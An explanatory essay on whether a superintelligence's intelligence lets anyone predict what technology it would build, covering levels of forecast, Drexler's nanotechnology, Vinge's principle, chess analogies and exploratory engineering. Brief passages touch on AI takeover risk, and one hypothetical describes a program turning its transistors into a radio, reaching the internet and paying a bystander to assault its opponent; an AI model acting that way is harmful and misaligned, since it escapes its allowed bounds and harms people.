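# Whether greater intelligence predicts the kind of technology a system would develop

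## What does it mean to predict technology from intelligence?

People who write about the future of artificial intelligence often infer what a system would build from how intelligent it would be. Some argue that a machine that could outthink every human scientist would soon have robots smaller than a cell, a cure for ageing and probes on their way to other stars. Others start from the same premise but conclude that the machine's technology would look like nothing anyone has imagined. How good either inference is depends a great deal on how much it claims about the technology.

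### Intelligence, superintelligence and the character of a technology

Intelligence and capability here both mean the ability to find actions that achieve a goal across many kinds of problem. This is close to Legg and Hutter's definition in *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007): "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They examined more than 70 existing definitions, by the count in *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026), and found three recurring features: intelligence belongs to an agent interacting with an environment, it relates to the agent's success at some goal, and it depends on how well the agent adapts to different goals and environments. Their definition leaves out learning and understanding because an agent needs both to succeed across many environments. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they also declined to add a clause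 about limited time and resources, which some other researchers wanted.

This is a measure of results. Two agents that reach the same goals equally well in the same environments are equally intelligent, even if they use different methods. A technology is a method, so we can't infer which technology an agent used from a high score alone.

A superintelligence is a system much better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive work, including research and engineering. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the usual definition in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), where he counted scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills among the fields in which such an intellect would excel. He later explained that the term excludes the chess computer Deep Blue, which was good at only one narrow thing. It also excludes the scientific community, which is too loosely integrated to count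 as an intellect and does many things worse than a single person, such as holding a real-time conversation. Bostrom (2009) points out in a short essay, *Superintelligence*, that such a system would by definition be better than us at inventing. That claim needs no evidence, but claims about what the system would invent can be contested.

The character of a technology is its function, mechanism and design, as distinct from how well it performs. For example, in *Engines of Creation* (1986), the American engineer K. Eric Drexler describes a digital computer as a collection of switches able to turn one another on and off, and electricity as only one way to work the switches. Charles Babbage designed a computer of brass gears in the 1800s. Two researchers at MIT built one out of Tinkertoys, a children's construction set, and it played tic-tac-toe. Drexler calculated that a mechanical computer with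 parts a few atoms wide and a billion bytes of storage would fit in a box a thousandth of a millimetre across. These machines have nearly the same function but differ enormously in performance.

### Five levels of claim

A forecast about a future system's technology can be timid or bold. Suppose the question is how the system will store energy. From safest to boldest, a forecaster might claim that:

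1. The system succeeds. It has power whenever it needs power. It might manage this with no storage at all, by working only when the sun shines.
2. Its technology reaches a certain performance. It can store twice as much energy per kilogram as a present-day lithium-ion battery.
3. Its technology has a certain function. The system builds a rechargeable store, which takes in electricity and gives it back on demand, rather than a fuel that burns once.
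4. The technology works by a certain mechanism. Ions move between two electrodes. No flywheel spins and no gas expands.
5. The technology has a certain design. The ions are lithium, one electrode is sulfur, and a ceramic sheet of a given thickness separates the two.

A claim about design implies a claim about mechanism, which usually implies one about function, and a more specific claim can't be more probable than the claims it implies. Suppose a forecaster is 95% sure that the system succeeds, 80% sure of its performance if it does, and then 70% sure of the function, 40% of the mechanism and 10% of the design, each assuming all the earlier claims are right. Multiplying these gives 53% for everything down to the function, 21% with the mechanism included and 2% for the whole forecast. So someone can be nearly certain that a superintelligence would solve its energy problem and have almost no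 idea what the battery would look like.

Performance doesn't fit neatly into this ordering, because very different devices can reach the same figure. But an extreme figure rules out some kinds of device. Burning a kilogram of petrol releases about 46 megajoules, and no chemical reaction yields a thousand times as much per kilogram, so predicting an energy store that dense also rules out every chemical battery.

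Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, put their own confidence at about the second level. Their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* contains a fictional extinction scenario with many speculative machines, including artificial versions of the ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins. On a companion web page about the scenario's ending, *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?*, they concede that the exact technology is hard to predict, but they think it is easier to predict that it would operate close to the physical limits. The machines they name are their best guesses at what such technology would look like.

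### The machines people have in mind

Most of the popular visions originate with Drexler or rely on his work. In a 1981 paper, he proposed that chemists who learned to design proteins could go on to build molecular machinery that holds reactive molecules in position with atomic precision. *Engines of Creation* brought the idea to a general audience. He wrote that all technology, from flint axes to silicon chips, handles atoms in bulk. Cells can control individual molecules. A ribosome reads a strand of RNA as instructions and joins amino acids in the order given, and an enzyme holds small molecules together until a bond forms.

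In the first stage of Drexler's plan, engineers design proteins that fold into useful parts and make simple machines from them. In the second, those protein machines build tougher ones out of metal, ceramic or diamond, which can survive heat, acid or a vacuum. Drexler calls some of these second-generation machines assemblers. An assembler holds a workpiece, bonds a small reactive molecule to a chosen spot, and repeats this under the control of a program until the object is complete. Drexler expected assemblers to arrive within ten to fifty years, by 2036 at the latest, and to make almost anything the laws of nature allow, including more assemblers. Chemists have disputed whether assemblers could work at all.

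This proposal is called molecular nanotechnology. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation, notes that "nanotechnology" without the adjective also covers carbon nanotubes, folded DNA and scanning microscopes. None of those can manufacture large objects by following a program.

If assemblers worked, goods might become very cheap. A review by Fourmilab of Drexler's 2013 book *Radical Abundance* describes a garage-sized factory that makes cars, boats and computers much as a printer makes pages, mostly from the most common elements on Earth and without waste. Medical nanorobots would work inside the body. The most detailed treatment of them is Robert Freitas's *Nanomedicine* (1999), which goes through what such a robot must be able to do: recognise and sort molecules, generate its own power, navigate, communicate with doctors, and disable viruses.

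Uploading, which the roboticist Hans Moravec popularised in the 1980s, means copying a mind into a computer. In Bostrom's account, a machine scans a brain slice by slice, software turns the scans into a three-dimensional map of the neurons and their connections, and a sufficiently large computer runs a model of the whole. The usual device for space settlement is the von Neumann probe, a spacecraft that builds copies of itself from what it finds on arrival. It is named after the mathematician John von Neumann, who worked out a theory of self-reproducing machines. In *A singularity q + a*, the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil (2005) combined much of this into a single forecast, predicting that machine intelligence would match human intelligence within 25 years and then far surpass it, with nanorobots in our bodies and brains, far longer lives, and an end to pollution and poverty.

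### Bostrom's list

None of these visions strictly requires a superintelligence. Drexler expected human engineers to build assemblers. The link to intelligence is explicit in Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. A superintelligence, he argued, would do research much better than any human and possibly better than all humans together. Technological progress would therefore speed up in every field, and the first superintelligence would probably soon develop any technology that people can already foresee. He named molecular manufacturing and then eight applications of it:

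- very powerful computers
- weapons that could probably disarm a nuclear power safely
- space travel, including von Neumann probes
- an end to ageing and disease
- fine control over human moods and motives
- uploading
- the revival of cryonics patients, people frozen at death in the hope of later treatment
- completely realistic virtual reality

The items make claims of different strengths. "Very powerful computers" is a claim about performance. An end to ageing is a claim about function, so drugs or gene therapy could fulfil it equally well. Uploading specifies a function and much of the mechanism. Molecular manufacturing is a mechanism, and in the 2003 paper the other eight items depend on it. By 2009 Bostrom had moved it into the list as one theoretically possible technology among several. This arrangement is safer because a cure for ageing could still be possible if assemblers turn out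 not to work.

The argument also depends on premises that Bostrom leaves unstated in that passage. The system or its owners must want the technology, no better alternative can displace it, and a shortage of good thinking must be what holds it back today. Anissimov and Mijic, in a popular series for the magazine *GOOD*, come close to asserting this last premise when they suggest that the most direct route to a molecular factory may run through smarter-than-human intelligence. The claim that development would happen "speedily" also needs its own support. In *The missing half of AI futurism debates*, the research group Epoch AI proposes estimating how much time or what resources a given AI would need to develop a particular technology, and says that almost nobody is doing this.

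### Two rival conclusions

Bostrom wrote that a superintelligence would develop the technologies we can foresee, along with many others of which we are "as yet clueless". Much of the disagreement is over which part of this claim to stress.

The argument for expecting the familiar machines starts from physics, which is the same for every engineer. People singled out assemblers, uploads and probes because known physics seemed to permit them and because they would be extremely useful. If the missing ingredient has been enough good designers, slow progress so far is only weak evidence against them. Biology lends some support. In *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that ribosomes already make materials other than protein, such as bone, through the proteins they produce, and that living things set only a lower bound on what is possible. People can accept this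 argument without thinking the list is complete.

Those who expect something else start from the list's origins. Human beings drew it up, mostly in the twentieth century, out of ideas they were able to describe. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, wrote the foreword to *Engines of Creation*, and in it he endorsed Arthur C. Clarke's view that nobody can predict the details of technology more than about half a century ahead. Minsky's reason is a good one: anyone who could see that clearly could probably build the thing much sooner. To know which design will win, a forecaster needs much of the knowledge that it takes to make the design work, and a superintelligence would have that knowledge where the forecaster does not. (Minsky thought Drexler's book sound all the same, because Drexler built on well-established science and gave several independent supports for each important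 step.)

Minsky's argument is a reason for uncertainty, but the claim that a superintelligence's technology would resemble nothing we have imagined is a sweeping prediction that rules out every proposal on record. To be confident of it, we would have to know that each proposal is far from the best available, and Minsky says we lack that foresight. The weaker claim that the list of proposals will miss important things is much easier to defend, and Bostrom already accepts it.

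The two camps may also be talking about different levels, what a technology does and how it works. A superintelligence could end ageing without putting robots in anyone's bloodstream. This would fulfil a prediction that ageing would end, but not a prediction that robots would do it. Whether the technology was "unlike anything we imagined" would depend on whether we compared its function or its mechanism.

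### What depends on the answer

An argument for catastrophic risk does not need the bolder levels of prediction. People are in danger if a hostile system has any means of overpowering them, and every workable route adds to the danger, including routes nobody has thought of. A proof that assemblers are impossible would weaken the argument only to the extent that it relied on them. Defence depends more on knowing which technologies to expect. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from the research organisation Forethought, lists bioweapons, drone swarms and nanotechnology among the coming dangers, along with technologies that nobody has yet concretely anticipated. A government can stockpile vaccines or screen orders for synthetic DNA, but it cannot inspect for a device that no one has described. If the worst dangers are of that sort, the remaining defence is control over the AI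 system itself.

Promises of utopia need more. Bostrom (2024), in *Deep Utopia*, imagines a world where human labour is obsolete and human nature entirely malleable. A promise like that fails unless particular functions arrive, and work well, for particular people. How much can turn on this is plain from Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, which asks what risk of universal death people alive today should accept in exchange for superintelligence. Without it, he supposes, they have 40 years left on average. With it, he assumes rejuvenation medicine good enough to hold everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07%, for a life expectancy of some 1,400 years. If *x* is the probability that the launch kills everyone, launching lengthens the average life when

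(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

that is, when *x* is below about 97%.

In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström rejects this reasoning as paternalistic, because it would give people radically longer lives at a 95% risk of killing everyone, whatever they themselves would prefer. His objection doesn't depend on a technology forecast, but the 97% acceptable risk in Bostrom's model depends on a forecast about medicine. Bostrom also considers a case in which ageing stays unsolved and superintelligence adds only 20 years. People would then have 60 years left rather than 1,400, and the acceptable risk drops to 33%. A forecaster who gives the rejuvenation medicine a one-in-ten chance, and otherwise expects the 20 extra years, gets an average of 194 years and a threshold of 79%. At one in a hundred, the threshold is still about 46%. Ordinary doubt about the medicine therefore lowers the threshold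 less than one might expect, and it falls close to 33% only if the forecaster is almost sure that the medicine will not come.

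## Can anyone predict what a smarter agent will do?

Early in his career, the American science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge wrote "Bookworm, Run!", a story about a chimpanzee whose intelligence a computer had amplified. The obvious sequel would have been about the first amplified human. When Vinge tried something similar, the editor John Campbell rejected it in a letter that began "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge advised other writers to keep superhuman minds offstage, or to show them only as children, in disguise or gone senile. His account appears in *Vinge's Law*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopaedia of AI alignment. The law, as Yudkowsky reworded it, is that a character can't be much smarter than its author.

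A fiction writer can spend months on a puzzle and then have a character solve it in seconds, so superhuman speed is easier to portray than superhuman quality of thought. The writer can also declare that a clever-sounding idea works, but forecasters can't. They can only name machines that a human has thought of, and some of those would fail if built.

### Vinge's principle

Outside fiction, the same idea is called Vinge's principle. According to Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, in any domain too complicated for perfect play, a less intelligent agent cannot predict the exact moves of a more intelligent one. The usual example is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov by 3.5 points to 2.5 in 1997 (*Chess and Informatics*). If you could predict Deep Blue's move in every position, you could make those moves yourself and play as well as it did. So anyone who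 can't play that well can't predict all its moves. Even Deep Blue's programmers couldn't do so without running the program.

This argument shows only that a weaker player can't predict every move. A club player can correctly guess many of a grandmaster's moves, because a capture or a check often leaves only one sensible reply. But if the club player gets 35 moves out of 40 right, the other five may well decide the game.

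Another objection, from a reader of the Arbital entry, is that anyone with enough paper could work through Deep Blue's program by hand and predict its moves exactly. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, so a person checking one position a second would need more than six years to reproduce one second of its play. Someone who did this would in effect play as well as Deep Blue, but very slowly, so the principle would still hold. The method also can't predict what a system that nobody has built will do, because there is no program to work through.

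Applied to technology, the copying argument mainly rules out predicting the design, much as Minsky's remark about foresight suggested. Anyone who could predict every ceramic layer of a superintelligence's battery would in effect have invented it, but predicting that it would build some kind of rechargeable battery doesn't require that ability.

### Deep Blue and RandomBlue

People who can't predict a smarter agent's actions may still be able to predict the outcome. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* defines the term as being less sure of what a smarter agent will do but more sure of the outcome it will reach. Yudkowsky gave an earlier example in his 2008 essay *Belief in Intelligence*, in which a friend drives him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. He can't guess a single turn, yet he is confident that they will arrive, and he would be just as confident if they had set out from a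 different house. That confidence requires him to believe that the friend wants him to catch the flight, plans well enough and knows the roads.

One reader found this unremarkable, since a thermostat allows the same kind of prediction. If you set it to 20°C, you can predict the room's temperature without knowing when the heating will come on, because the thermostat switches the heating on and off as needed to maintain that temperature. The comparison fairly describes how the prediction works, but it leaves a puzzle about the probabilities.

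Arbital illustrates the puzzle with a thought experiment. You are playing chess against Deep Blue, which is White and so has 20 legal first moves. You have no idea which it will choose, so you give each a 5% probability. These forecasts are well calibrated, meaning that over many such turns the moves you gave 5% will come up 5% of the time, but they are not much use. Now replace Deep Blue with RandomBlue, a program that picks each move at random using the probabilities you would have given for Deep Blue. Your forecasts for the two programs are the same in every position, yet you expect Deep Blue to beat you easily and RandomBlue to leave its pieces where you can take them.

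At first sight these beliefs contradict each other. The rules of chess fix the result of any complete sequence of moves, so the chance that your opponent wins ought to be

P(win) = Σ P(*g*) × W(*g*),

where the sum runs over every possible game *g*, P(*g*) is the product of the probabilities of all the moves in that game, and W(*g*) is 1 if your opponent wins it and 0 otherwise. If you gave both opponents the same probabilities in every position, and you would reply to both in the same way, the two sums are equal. You should then expect the same result against either.

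Nobody can work out this sum, because with 20 choices a turn and 40 moves a side, there are about 10^104 games. The 5% for RandomBlue reflects a random draw, whereas you gave each of Deep Blue's moves 5% only because you don't know which is best, even though the answer follows from rules you know. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of agents that are smaller than the world they reason about, calls this ignorance logical uncertainty, meaning uncertainty about the consequences of one's own beliefs. Standard probability theory assumes a logically omniscient reasoner, who has no such uncertainty. That reasoner would see which moves win and expect a strong player to choose among them, so it would not have given every Deep Blue move 5%. The puzzle arises only for reasoners with limited computing power, including all real chess players.

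A simpler game shows that you can predict a player's success without predicting its choices. In each of ten rounds, a prize is hidden in one of two closed boxes, and you can't tell which. One player can see through the lids, and the other chooses by tossing a coin. In every round, you give each player a 50% chance of choosing the left-hand box. But you are certain that the first player will collect all ten prizes, and you give the second about one chance in a thousand of doing so. This is because you know the first player will always choose the box with the prize, even though you don't know which box that is. In chess, the unknown is the strength of each move, which nobody has hidden and you could in principle work out.

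The boxes also show why a surprising choice can mean that one player has probably won but the other has probably lost. Suppose a clue makes you 90% sure that the prize is on the left, and the second player now chooses at random using your probabilities instead of tossing a coin. This player picks the right-hand box one time in ten, and when that happens, you still think there is a 90% chance that the box is empty. When the player who can see the prize picks the right-hand box, you conclude that your clue misled you and the prize is there.

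The same inference applies in chess, but it is less certain because Deep Blue can make mistakes. If Deep Blue makes a move that you rated poorly, it has calculated that this move is better than all the others, including your favourite. Your favourite may be worse than you thought, but that alone wouldn't make a bad-looking move better than every other option, so you mostly conclude that the move is stronger than you thought and that you are in more trouble than you realised. If RandomBlue makes the same move, it chose at random, so you still have reason to rate the move poorly and you expect to win sooner.

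Yudkowsky and Soares bring the example up to date on the companion website to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*. They could not predict the moves of Stockfish 17, a chess program much stronger than Deep Blue, but they could easily predict who would win. In a footnote they add that a surprising move from a stronger player teaches you a new fact about what follows from the rules. (Go professionals have had the same experience with programs whose moves at first looked like errors.)

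How badly RandomBlue plays depends on whose probabilities it uses. Yudkowsky's first version, in *Expected Creative Surprises*, used Yudkowsky's own guesses about Kasparov's moves, so it would occasionally open with a terrible pawn move that Kasparov would never play. Commenters objected that anyone so sure of this should give the move zero probability, and then the random player would never make it. That removes the blunders a weak player can recognise, but a weak player can't tell all the terrible moves from the brilliant ones and has to give both some probability. If blunders get just 2% of the probability in each position, a 40-move game has about a 55% chance of containing at least one. Another commenter imagined a random player that used Kasparov's own forecasts of his moves. It would be extremely strong, and if Kasparov could solve chess completely, it would play exactly as well as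 he did.

### Strategies that nobody has listed

We often don't know what options an agent has, whereas a chess player at least knows the legal moves. In *Cognitive uncontainability*, Yudkowsky (2015) calls an agent cognitively uncontainable when people can't hold all of its possible strategies in their minds or say precisely what it can and can't do. To a novice, a strong chess program is uncontainable on the board but containable in the wider world, because the novice knows that it won't reach out and knock the pieces over. A program that is less competent than a person overall may still surprise us by searching among options that people find hard to think about, so a strange design doesn't prove that its designer is smarter than we are.

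In the strong form, the agent knows facts that we don't, and we wouldn't recognise its solution even if we saw it in advance. Yudkowsky imagines someone in the eleventh century who wants to cool a house. Running river water over nearby surfaces would make sense to this person, but a sketch of an air conditioner wouldn't. An air conditioner pumps a fluid around a loop. The fluid takes up heat as it evaporates indoors, and the machine then compresses it so that it condenses outdoors and gives off the heat. Someone who didn't know that a fluid behaves like this couldn't see from the sketch why the machine would cool a room.

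An eleventh-century forecaster could still have reasonably predicted that a more capable civilisation would find a way to cool houses, because people already wanted cool houses. But the forecaster could not have predicted the mechanism or set a sensible upper limit on that civilisation's technology. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* asks what would have happened if people in the tenth century had used their own understanding of the world to set an upper limit on the technology of the twentieth. They would presumably have set it much too low.

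But the air conditioner example is at least partly about knowledge. The engineers who built the first one had much the same brains as their eleventh-century ancestors, but centuries more accumulated knowledge. A superintelligence would put us in the position of people in the eleventh century only if it learned important facts that we lack. Physicists today know far more about what ordinary matter can do than anyone did then, so the analogy may overstate our ignorance.

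Surprises of both kinds are more likely in what Yudkowsky calls a rich domain. The encyclopaedia entry *Rich domain* gives two conditions: the space of options is too large and irregular for us to find all the best strategies, and the known rules don't let us easily prove that some event can't happen. Its examples range from tic-tac-toe through chess and Go to the human brain, the internet and the real world as a whole. Arbital also requires that more computing power keep yielding better solutions. A safe with a billion combinations doesn't qualify if a near miss gives no sign of being near, because even a genius would have to try the combinations one by one.

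Tic-tac-toe is the clearest exception to Vinge's principle. There are at most 362,880 orders in which to fill the nine squares, and a person who has learned the basic strategies can play perfectly and force a draw against any opponent, however intelligent, so superhuman play is impossible. This assumes that the opponent can only make legal moves. Yudkowsky's counterexample is a program that turns its own transistors into a radio, gets onto the internet and offers a bystander $20,000 to punch its opponent in the face.

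Some engineering problems have a known best answer too. Mathematicians have proved that a sphere encloses the most volume for a given surface area, so if that were the only requirement for a tank, a superintelligence would choose a sphere, as we would. But a real tank also has to withstand pressure, fit beside other tanks and be easy to make. How much each of these matters depends on the rest of the machine, which could be designed in an enormous number of ways.

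### From chess to engineering

The chess argument's most persuasive conclusion is that the stronger player will win, but this relies on facts about chess that may have no counterpart in technology.

We can predict the outcome of Deep Blue's games partly because we know what it is trying to achieve. In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky points out that he can predict the outcome of Kasparov's game because he knows Kasparov's goals. If the friend driving him to the airport in his other example secretly wanted him to stay another day, the friend's skill would make him less likely to catch his flight. Bostrom's forecast of an end to ageing therefore needs the premise that the system or its owners want to end it.

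The reader who raised the thermostat also pointed out that we know from Kasparov's record that he can win, even though we know almost nothing about how he does it. No superintelligence has a record yet. The definition of the word partly makes up for this, since a system that did worse than human researchers wouldn't be one. But a system that would outperform every human researcher might still be unable to solve a particular problem.

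To predict that an agent will succeed, we need evidence that its goal is achievable as well as evidence that the agent is good. This matters more in engineering than in chess, because a chess player only has to do better than an opponent who makes mistakes, while a machine has to work. An engineer can be far better than all others and still not build a perpetual motion machine. Even at chess, skill can't overcome every handicap, and Deep Blue would have had little chance against Kasparov if it had started each game without its queen. One way to show that a goal is achievable is to find a method that would certainly work, because a competent agent with that method available should do at least as well by its own standards.

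You could always be calibrated about Deep Blue by spreading your probability evenly over its legal moves, but nobody has a complete list of possible technologies. As a commenter on *Expected Creative Surprises* observed, an early forecaster of computing might have allowed for trackballs and tablets but never have considered a computer that people could talk to. A forecaster who divides the whole 100% among known proposals implicitly gives zero probability to any technology nobody has thought of yet.

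People can infer some things about a technology without knowing its goal. In an example from Arbital, people find a giant alien machine. They could guess that its metal pipes were hard so that they would keep their shape, and that its superconducting cables were an efficient way to carry power, without knowing what the power was for. The example is of limited help to a forecaster, who has to predict the pipes without having a machine to examine. Still, it suggests that the safest predictions are about tasks that many different goals would require, such as moving energy.

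Someone who tries to describe a superintelligence's technology in full, choosing whatever looks most likely at each step, will produce something like a game played by RandomBlue. Each choice may be defensible on its own, but the full description will probably contain blunders that the real system would not make.

### Unpredictable technology and unfamiliar technology

Vinge went well beyond the principle named after him. In his 1993 essay *Technological Singularity*, he wrote that science-fiction writers increasingly felt "an opaque wall across the future". He later told the magazine Reason that events after the arrival of superhuman minds are as unimaginable to us "as opera is to a flatworm". Arbital rejects the idea that we can know nothing about minds smarter than our own. The flatworm is also a poor comparison, because it has no idea of opera, while people have already described assemblers,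 uploads and von Neumann probes in some detail. Like Minsky's argument, Vinge's principle is a reason to be unsure which of these a superintelligence would build, but not to rule them all out.

Suppose, for illustration, that there are 71 visions of how a superintelligence would manufacture things, and that exactly one of them will be right. A forecaster gives molecular nanotechnology a 30% chance and each of the other seventy 1%. Molecular nanotechnology is then the best single guess, thirty times as probable as any rival, but it is probably wrong, because there is a 70% chance that one of the others is right. An enthusiast who calls it the most likely technology and a sceptic who calls it unlikely could therefore appear to disagree while accepting the same forecast.

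How likely the winner is to be "unlike anything we imagined" depends on how many of the other seventy visions people have already described. If they have described forty, the winner has a 30% + 40% = 70% chance of being familiar. If they have described none, that chance falls to 30%, but the technology is no harder to predict.

By the same arithmetic, the forecaster can be more confident about what a technology will do than about how it will work. If molecular nanotechnology and fifty of the other methods would all make goods very cheap, the forecaster can be 80% sure of cheap goods without giving any one method more than a 30% chance.

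Forecasters do sometimes get the mechanism right. Vinge conceded that a bright person like Mark Twain could predict television. The economist Robin Hanson gives a better-documented case in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). In 1962 the American engineer Douglas Engelbart understood a good deal about what computer tools would look like, and in 1968 his team demonstrated a mouse, hypertext, email and video conferencing to a thousand computer professionals. However, Engelbart was predicting the work of people about as clever as himself, and he helped make the prediction true by building the tools. He also lacked the finished designs. His team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s, and Hanson explains its limited success by arguing that useful tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

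This leaves open where a figure like 30% should come from. In *Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc*, Yudkowsky describes an Australian who put his chance of winning the lottery at fifty-fifty, because he would either win or not. The man treated the two outcomes as equally likely, although only one of millions of combinations of balls would win. Yudkowsky calls "you won't win" an antiprediction, a claim that can sound bold but rules out only a very small part of the possibilities. "Aliens won't look like humans" is another.

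By the same reasoning, a superintelligence probably won't build any particular machine that a futurist has described in great detail. But we can't work out how improbable a broader proposal is by counting possibilities. Molecular nanotechnology gets a probability of 50% if we treat it and "something else" as equally likely, but 1.4% if we treat it as one of 71 equally likely visions. Counting works for a lottery because every combination of balls is equally likely, but some technologies work far better than others, and people didn't choose their proposals at random. When Yudkowsky predicted that aliens would have no sense of humour, Carl Shulman, a researcher who took part in the same debate, replied that useful traits tend to be common, so the fact that humans have one is some evidence that other minds would. Another commenter answered that there are probably many other ways to solve whatever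 problem humour solves. Similarly, human engineers proposed assemblers because they would be useful, which is some evidence that a better engineer would want them too, but a better engineer might also know another way to do the same job.

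## What can be known about a technology before anyone can build it?

An agent's skill is a reason to expect success only at things that can be done. Physics sometimes settles whether a machine could work decades before anyone is able to make it. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, a Russian schoolteacher, published a formula for the speed a rocket gains by burning its fuel:

speed gained = *u* × ln(*m*₀ / *m*₁),

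where *u* is the speed of the exhaust, *m*₀ is the rocket's mass with full tanks and *m*₁ is its mass with empty ones. In round numbers, reaching orbit takes 9 kilometres per second, and the exhaust of a chemical rocket leaves at 3. The full rocket must then weigh *e*³, or about 20, times as much as the empty one, so 95% of it has to be fuel. If the tanks and engines make up 10% of the weight, it can't reach orbit even with no cargo.

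A designer can also split the rocket into three stages that each add 3 kilometres per second. Each stage burns 63% of the weight it starts with, drops its own tanks and engines (another 10%) and passes on the remaining 27%. After three stages, about 2% of the original weight is in orbit, which is enough for a satellite. Sputnik flew in 1957, 54 years after the formula appeared.

### Exploratory engineering

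Drexler uses the term "exploratory engineering" for using known physics to show what a machine could do before anyone can build it. In Futurismic's *Predicting future technologies with Eric Drexler*, he gives the example of rockets. In the early twentieth century, nobody had the metalworking techniques or the experience to make a large space vehicle. But engineers understood rocket propulsion and could estimate the strength and weight of a big aluminium structure, which was enough for those who studied the matter to be confident that multistage rockets could reach orbit. This work resembles the first phase of ordinary design, but according to LessWrong's *Exploratory engineering*, it leads to an understanding of what future factories could produce rather than to a product.

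In the third chapter of *Engines of Creation*, Drexler distinguished foreseeing a technology from predicting science. Nobody can say what scientists will discover, because that would mean knowing it already. Foreseeing a machine that needs no new discoveries is difficult but possible. His example was Leonardo da Vinci, who understood gears and levers well enough to draw machines that would work, but had no science of aerodynamics, so his flying machines would have failed.

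The method needs rules, because no experiment will catch the designer's mistakes. Drexler set some out in an appendix to *Nanosystems* (1992), his technical book on molecular machinery, and Phoenix quotes the main ones in *Science vs. engineering vs. theoretical applied nanotechnology*. The designer rejects any device that would break the second law of thermodynamics or need a material stronger than those already known or described by accepted physical models. The second rule is deliberately too strict. Someone may well discover a stronger material, but the design shouldn't depend on it. Drexler devotes seven chapters of *Nanosystems* to physical principles, including the jitter that heat causes in small parts, radiation damage and errors in placing molecules, before he turns to designing gears, pumps and computers.

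*Theoretical Applied Science* (Szabo, 1994), named after Drexler's other term for the method, gives two examples of proposals that fail the test. Wormholes rest on physics that is too new, and reliable long-range weather forecasts would need a scientific advance that nobody has made. *Exploratory Engineering in Artificial Intelligence* (Muehlhauser and Hibbard, 2014) applies the same standard to AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that weighs every possible action in every possible universe. No computer could run the original version, so the paper excludes it and uses only variants that need a finite amount of computation.

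Exploratory engineers also leave wide margins. A company that makes bridges can't use ten times as much steel as necessary, because a rival would underbid it. An exploratory engineer has no customers and can waste material, speed and energy, provided the machine still does something remarkable. The conclusion then still holds if the estimate of a part's strength is wrong by a factor of three.

Drexler limited the method to finding "lower bounds to the performance achievable with physically possible classes of devices." Lower bounds are much easier to establish than upper ones. An engineer needs only one design that works to show that people can store at least a certain amount of energy in a kilogram, but would have to rule out every possible design, including those no one has thought of, to show that nobody can ever store more.

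Having several candidate designs also helps, because only one has to work. Five rival theories of a phenomenon, by contrast, leave scientists in doubt, since at most one is right. If engineers have five designs for a pump, each with an independent 40% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.6⁵, or 92%. But if all five need the same unproven bearing, their chances are not independent, and five designs may be hardly better than one.

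Szabo insists that the purpose of such analysis is to show what can happen, not to forecast what will. He wanted planners to treat molecular nanotechnology as one option among others, and he warned that hopes of seeing assemblers soon distracted people from the real value of Drexler's work. He also accepted that someone would have to find a commercially viable path from present technology to the proposed machines, across what another writer called the "product desert".

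### An artificial red blood cell

Freitas's best-known design, the respirocyte, shows what the method can establish. In 1998 he used it to explore how well a machine could do the job of a red blood cell. A human red blood cell is about seven thousandths of a millimetre across and carries oxygen on some 280 million molecules of the protein haemoglobin. The respirocyte is a hollow sphere a thousandth of a millimetre wide, designed to carry gas under pressure. Freitas (2000) gives it 18 billion structural atoms, each in an exact position, and room for 9 billion stored molecules.

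Freitas's central calculation was a conservative estimate that a tank this small, made from a single crystal of diamond or corundum, would withstand 100,000 atmospheres, as Yudkowsky and Soares report on the companion website to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. His design fills it to only 1,000, for a hundredfold safety margin. At that pressure, the respirocytes would still deliver 236 times as much oxygen to the body's tissues as the same volume of natural red cells, and they would also carry away carbon dioxide. A person with enough of them could hold their breath for about four hours.

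A textbook formula gives a rough check on the margin. In a thin spherical shell, the stress in the wall is

*S* = *P* × *r* / (2*t*),

where *P* is the pressure inside, *r* the radius and *t* the thickness of the wall. Take a radius of 500 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre) and, for illustration, a wall 50 nanometres thick. A pressure of 1,000 atmospheres is about 0.1 gigapascals, so the stress is 0.5 gigapascals, which good steel can stand. At 100,000 atmospheres it would be 50 gigapascals, a load for flawless diamond. So the tank would hold even if Freitas had greatly overestimated the strength of tiny diamond shells. He could also give up a good deal of performance. Filled to 100 atmospheres instead of 1,000, the respirocytes would still deliver more than twenty times as much oxygen as natural cells.

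Other parts of the design are less certain. A plain tank that leaked oxygen steadily would be useless once it was empty, and without help from natural cells, a cubic centimetre of such tanks would supply the body for only about two minutes. Freitas therefore added pumps to refill the tanks in the lungs, an engine that burns glucose from the blood, chemical and pressure sensors, and a computer that a doctor could reprogram with sound waves. He also checked whether the spheres would settle out of the blood. Each addition solves a problem but could itself fail. He discusses the body's reaction fairly briefly, saying that the surface can be diamond, which is so inert that manufacturers already put diamond-like coatings on some medical devices. This is a reasonable start, but a coating on an implant is weak evidence about trillions of loose particles in the bloodstream.

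Nobody can make the respirocyte, Freitas's design for a diamond sphere that would carry oxygen in the blood. Yudkowsky and Soares compare it to a flawless one-kilogram ball of diamond, which is easy to describe and very hard to produce. They think Freitas's exact design might not work and would very probably not be the best available. Those doubts don't rule out some other device that carries oxygen hundreds of times better than a red blood cell. The respirocyte therefore supports a claim about possible performance much more than a prediction that anyone will one day inject diamond spheres.

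### Machines chosen because they are easy to analyse

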